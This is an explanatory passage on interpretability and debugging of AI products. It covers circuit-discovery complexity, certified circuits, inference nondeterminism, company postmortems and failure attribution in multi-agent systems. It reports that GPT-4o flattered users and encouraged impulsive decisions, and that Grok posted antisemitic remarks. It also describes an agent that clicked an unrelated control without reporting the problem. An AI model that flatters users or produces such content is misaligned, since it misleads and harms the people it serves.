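No algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. A network has a fixed number of components, so its smallest circuit could in principle be found by trying every subset of them, but the number of subsets makes this impractical. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the problem are intractable even for simple multi-layer perceptrons. No algorithm can solve every case of these versions in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. For some versions, even finding a good approximation is intractable.

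These results are for the worst case, so trained networks may be easier. They also don't rule out less demanding goals, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. The examples come from their six-component network.

| Kind of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
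| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of components | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | As above, and no faithful circuit is smaller | *v*₁ |

The second example shows that a search that removes one part at a time can miss a smaller circuit. Removing either *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone leaves the other to make the output wrong, but removing both leaves *v*₁, which gives the correct output. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number of tests that grows with the square of the network's size.

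The search is easier if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single pass through the components, removing each one if the circuit stays faithful without it, then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. The six-component network doesn't have this property, because adding *v*₂ to the circuit containing only *v*₁ makes it unfaithful. Negative name movers suggest that language models may not have it either.

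### What can be proved about a circuit?

An ordinary faithfulness score covers only the prompts in the test. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's outputs stay within a chosen distance of the network's for every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. They join the network to a copy of the circuit, give both the same input, and use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs, to check that the two outputs never differ by more than the chosen distance. A similar construction covers a range of replacement values for the ablated components, which makes the test less dependent on an arbitrary choice of one value.

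They compared the provable search with one that tested each removal only on sampled inputs. The table shows how often the sampling-based search's circuits stayed faithful across the whole region, and how long the provable search took for each circuit.

| Images | Sampled circuits that stayed faithful | Time for a provable circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
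| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second. The provable circuits all stayed faithful, as their proofs guarantee, and were only slightly larger. On the photographs, they averaged 19 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) instead of 16. But these are small vision networks, and current verifiers cannot handle large language models.

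Hadad and colleagues also look for the smallest circuit by finding blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. A circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the size of the smallest selection that includes a member of every set is a lower limit on the circuit's size. In the model that needs A or B, the only essential blocking set contains A and B, so the smallest circuit is A alone or B alone. Either circuit is provably minimal but incomplete, because it leaves out the other component, which acts as a backup.

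#### Circuits that survive a change of dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove something different: that a circuit would stay the same if someone changed a few of the examples used to find it. Their method works with any algorithm for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example with a fixed probability *p* and find a circuit from those that remain. Repeat this 1,000 times.
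2. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share *τ* of the circuits, and rule it out if it is absent from more than that share.
3. Leave out the undecided components too, but without a guarantee.

The decisions in step 2 then hold for any dataset that differs by at most *r* additions, deletions or substitutions, where

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

The shares are estimates, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. With the usual settings for images, *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the formula gives a radius of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. The largest radius reported is 59, which requires deleting about 99% of the examples each time, so it needs a large dataset. Reusing earlier calculations keeps the total computing time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

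On GPT-2 Small, certified circuits for the indirect-object task reached full accuracy with 13% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for EAP-IG alone. On the year-completion task, they needed 1% instead of 4%. Many of the unstable edges they leave out therefore seem unnecessary for the task.

The guarantee covers the circuit's stability but not its faithfulness, and in tests on images the certified circuits behaved very differently from the full network. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the network was right 7% of the time and the circuits were right 94% of the time. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would get a perfect score. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong may be a useful classifier, but it does not explain the network's mistakes.

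## How is an AI product's output traced through the code around the model?

Suppose a postal company's chatbot tells a customer that posting a 30 kg parcel costs 10, when the right price is 15. The mistake may have arisen inside the network, where patching or an attribution graph could help find it. The chatbot's search may instead have found an old price list, or a router may have sent the question to a badly configured server. An engineer first has to work out which part of the product to examine.

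### One request, stage by stage

When the question arrives, a router picks a server to handle it. Software then assembles the text the model will read. This text includes the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions. It also includes any documents found by a search, a step called retrieval. A tokeniser turns the text into tokens. The server runs the model on them using kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular kind of chip. A sampler uses the probabilities the model computes to pick each new token. If the output is a request to use a tool, such as a price calculator, other code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A filter may then block or replace the finished reply.

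| Stage | A change that could alter the answer | A record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The question goes to a server with a different model or configuration | The server, model version and configuration used |
| System prompt | Someone edits an instruction, or old code adds one | The complete assembled text, not just the prompt file |
| Retrieval | The search returns last year's price list | The search query and the version of each document returned |
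| Tokenisation | Software cuts off the start of a long conversation | The exact tokens the model received |
| Model weights | An update changes the response to the same tokens | A checksum, which changes if the weights file does |
| Kernels | A different chip, compiler or batch size changes the rounding | Hardware, software versions, batch size and logits |
| Sampling | A new setting makes unlikely tokens more common | The settings, the random seed and each token's probability |
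| Tools | The calculator fails or uses an old weight threshold | Each call, with its inputs, result and time |
| Filters | A filter replaces a correct answer with a stock reply | The reply before and after filtering |

The record of the exact tokens is especially useful because it separates errors in the model's input from errors introduced later. If the tokens contain the wrong price, the engineer can check retrieval, tools and the other code that supplied them. If they contain the right price, the engineer can run the same tokens on a server known to work. A correct answer from that server would suggest a fault in the original server's weights, kernels or sampler, while another wrong answer would make the model itself the likely cause.

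One run is rarely enough, because sampling is random. If the wrong price appears in 5% of replies, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### How can an answer depend on other people's requests?

Engineers can remove the sampler's randomness by setting its temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token. The same prompt can still produce different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers process requests together in batches.

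Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 after each addition and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds up to 1,240.

A kernel can keep each sum on one of the chip's cores when the batch is large enough to give every core work. With a smaller batch, it may split a sum between several cores, which changes the order of addition and can change the last digits of the logits. The batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, can therefore change which of two almost tied tokens ranks first, and every later token then follows from a different text.

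Thinking Machines found that a language model's forward pass normally avoids operations whose results depend on the order in which cores finish. That unpredictable order is a common explanation for why the same prompt can produce different outputs, but it usually isn't the cause. Given exactly the same batch, the server produces exactly the same output.

To measure the effect, they gave a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions. They all matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These kernels slowed inference. In a separate speed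 test with a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42, even with an improved attention kernel.

The most common version accounted for only 78 of the 1,000 replies, so two replies picked at random would have differed more than 90% of the time. Therefore, even at temperature 0, an engineer who edits the system prompt and gets a different reply can't assume that the edit caused it. They also need to know how often the reply changes without an edit. The test used a single prompt with long replies, and shorter replies would have fewer chances to diverge.

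### Why does changing anything change everything?

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up a problem with learned systems as "changing anything changes everything". Training adjusts all of a model's weights together, so changing one input can alter how the model uses the others.

A regression with two inputs is enough to show this. A company estimates the true weight of each parcel from the readings of two scales, A and B:

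estimate = *a* × (reading A) + *b* × (reading B)

All the numbers are differences from the average, and the true weights have a variance of 1. Scale A is exact. Scale B makes random errors that also have a variance of 1, so its readings have a variance of 2. The best values of *a* and *b* satisfy

*a* + *b* = 1

*a* + 2*b* = 1

which gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The model ignores scale B.

The company then replaces scale A with one that is as inaccurate as scale B, with errors of its own, and retrains the model. The equations become

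2*a* + *b* = 1

*a* + 2*b* = 1

and both *a* and *b* are now ⅓. An engineer who compares the two models will see that scale B has gone from having no influence to having as much as scale A, and may look for a change in scale B that never happened.

The effect can spread to code outside the model. Suppose the company adds a surcharge when a parcel's estimated weight is above the average by more than one standard deviation of the true weights. The new estimates vary less than the old ones because the regression pulls unreliable readings towards the average. If the weights and errors follow a normal distribution, the share of parcels with a surcharge falls from 16% to 11%, even though nobody has edited the surcharge rule.

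### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Three companies published explanations of serious faults in their chatbots in 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the claims in them, because the companies control the logs and the code.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed. In early August 2025, users began to complain that the company's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and that it opened an investigation in late August. It found three bugs:

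| Bug | Symptom | Began | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Corrected from 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on servers with TPUs (Google's AI chips) | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 25 August | Reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The most probable token sometimes went missing | 25 or 26 August | Reversed from 4 to 12 September |

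The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of these requests. The router tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise in complaints with the load-balancing change.

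An earlier repair had hidden the compiler bug. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so different steps could rank different tokens first. In August they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The output had been safe as long as either the method or the workaround worked, and the same kind of redundancy hides backup heads in a network.

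This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared could also depend on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers wrote a short program that reproduced it on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, which showed that the calculation was sound. They confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where they reversed the change as a precaution. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), they linked Claude Opus 3 to the problem only on 12 September. The postmortem doesn't describe the test that isolated the routing error.

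Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to any one cause. Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

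### xAI's explanation of Grok's extremist posts

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, first said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company later blamed a code change. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions, and that the update was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports the company's claim that an outdated instruction in the system prompt led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones.

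xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is true only in the sense that the model had not changed. Grok's posts needed both the instructions and a model that would follow them in this way. An engineer could measure the instructions' effect by giving the same model the same input posts with and without the instructions, then removing the added lines one at a time. They could measure the model's effect by giving the same instructions to another model. If that model produced nothing extremist, Grok's posts depended on the model too.

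*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* describes an earlier incident involving Grok's system prompt. Users noticed the problem first, and xAI attributed it to an unauthorised change. The company promised constant monitoring and said it would publish the system prompt. The published file would not show instructions that other code adds later, so an engineer needs a record of the complete prompt.

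### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI says the problem was clear by 27 April. The company changed the system prompt that night and began returning to the previous model the next day.

OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment that several changes in the update may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial on its own. They included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI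 believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose training favours whichever reply earns the higher reward, and a candid reply starts 4 points ahead of a flattering one. Two changes each add 3 points to the flattering reply. With either change alone, the candid reply still leads by 1 point, but with both it trails by 2.

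Returning to the old model reversed all the changes at once, so it showed that the update was responsible but not which parts of it. Separating the effects of three changes would require training a model for each of the eight combinations. The emergency edit to the system prompt doesn't locate the cause either, since OpenAI says the edit removed much of the harm but blames training for the problem. Similarly, editing one layer of a model can correct a fact that the model recalls elsewhere.

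OpenAI had tested the combined model before release, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it now calls wrong.

### Which agent made the decisive mistake?

Many AI products now use agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in steps. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work, so one might plan while another browses the web. If the final answer is wrong, the cause can be hard to find because the log may contain a hundred steps that each look reasonable.

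Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) to test whether language models can find the decisive mistake in a failed task. This is the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The benchmark contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Three experts read the logs to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took each expert between 23 and 31 hours. They were unsure about 15–30% of their answers and settled those by discussion.

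The table gives the results for GPT-4o, averaged over two kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

| How the model read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step, stopping at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

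Reading the whole log at once helped the model choose between agents, but the model found the step less often than guessing would. Choosing halves of the log resembles bisection, except that the model only judges which half looks wrong, without running anything. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the correct step. They were more useful for finding patterns across many failures, since all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often in one of the systems.

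GPT-4o is now an old model, and small changes to the method also improve accuracy. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy on steps from 6% to 24% in one setting by numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that *DuoTrace*, a filter that first picks out suspicious parts of the log, improved accuracy on agents by 11.2% and on steps by 7.7%.

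### Why might there be no decisive step?

Some of the models' answers may have been marked wrong because the labels were questionable. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When cases and found the labelled step doubtful in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones.

In nine of the doubtful cases, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, a planning agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

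Two mistakes can also combine like the inputs of an OR function, where either is enough to ruin the result and so neither is decisive, or like those of an AND function, where they do harm only together and so both are decisive. Who&When's definition avoids the OR problem by assuming that the later steps will be correct once the first mistake is fixed, but a real agent might still make the second one.

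A failure can also build up gradually. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure how likely an agent is to succeed if it continues from each point in a failed run. They call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. Here are two invented runs:

| Chance of success | At the start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
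|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 60% | 60% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Erosion | 60% | 45% | 30% | 15% | 0% |

Step 2 in the first run accounts for 50 of the 60 points lost. In the second run, each step accounts for 15 points, so there is no good reason to blame one more than another.

### Rerunning the system with a change

Newer methods change a step and run the system again, because a log can't show what would have happened if the step had been different. Ma and colleagues' tool, DoVer, divides a failed run into separate attempts and asks a language model to propose what went wrong in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction at the suspected point of failure, keeps everything before it, and runs the rest three times. The edits produced a correct result in 18% of reruns on the Who&When tasks, 28% on a set of easier tasks and 49% on mathematics problems.

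DoVer counts a proposed cause as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. But between 29% and 67% of the proposals, depending on the tasks, remained inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. One edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases. The original problem in those cases was missing software, which doesn't correspond to any step in the log.

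A rerun can also succeed by luck, or because the new instruction gives the agent extra help. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and treats the step as a cause if any of them leads to success, so trying more replacements makes a step more likely to count as a cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead lets the same agent choose the step again and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. It uses Shapley values to handle interactions between steps, but has so far been validated only on artificial cases.

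Another approach is to create failures whose cause is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which succeeds the original benchmark and contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the cases that then failed. This gives more reliable labels than reading logs does, but every failure has a decisive step by design, so the benchmark can't show how a method handles gradual failures. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for some methods of fault localisation in code.

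Shen and colleagues study natural failures, but their method needs far more computing time. They studied single coding agents on software repair tasks and restarted each failed run from many of its steps, an average of 331 times per run. They then asked four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in 47 failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the chance of success dropped most. The measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 different steps the models named. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

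The count of 7 depends on locating the largest drop correctly, but the researchers had taken their full sample on both sides of that drop in only 13 runs. The result for the 95 steps is stronger because they tested those steps directly, though with as few as 16 restarts on each side, they could have missed a drop of ten percentage points. In a calculation from the recorded runs, restarting at the point indicated by the measured curves raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a model had placed the mistake slightly lowered it.

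### Does the rerun start from the same place?

All these comparisons assume that the restored system is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on saved states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed set of rules in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The saved copies had the same checksums as the originals, but they behaved differently from the live run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

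The saved state did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tool calls that failed after the restart were different from those that failed in the live run. Five restored copies always agreed with one another because they all started from the same wrong position. Someone who compared only the copies would have concluded that the restoration worked. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference from the live run.

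The final results were the same in every case, so it isn't clear how much such differences matter in practice. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that none of the rerun methods they reviewed, which include DoVer, CausalFlow, Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro, had measured how closely a restored run matches the original. Shen and colleagues did compare each replayed step with the record, and discarded the 24 of 94 runs that differed. Even a perfect copy of the environment may not reproduce a run if the agent uses a model hosted by another company, since the model's replies can change with the number of requests the server processes together. In that case, a researcher has to run the edited and unedited versions many times and compare how often each succeeds.

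Editing the log can also leave the rest of the system unchanged. If an agent deleted the wrong file at step 10, correcting that step in the text the agent reads will not bring the file back. The agent then continues with a history that doesn't match its files, which could never happen in a real run. To test the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to either restart from before step 10 or restore the file in addition to editing the log.
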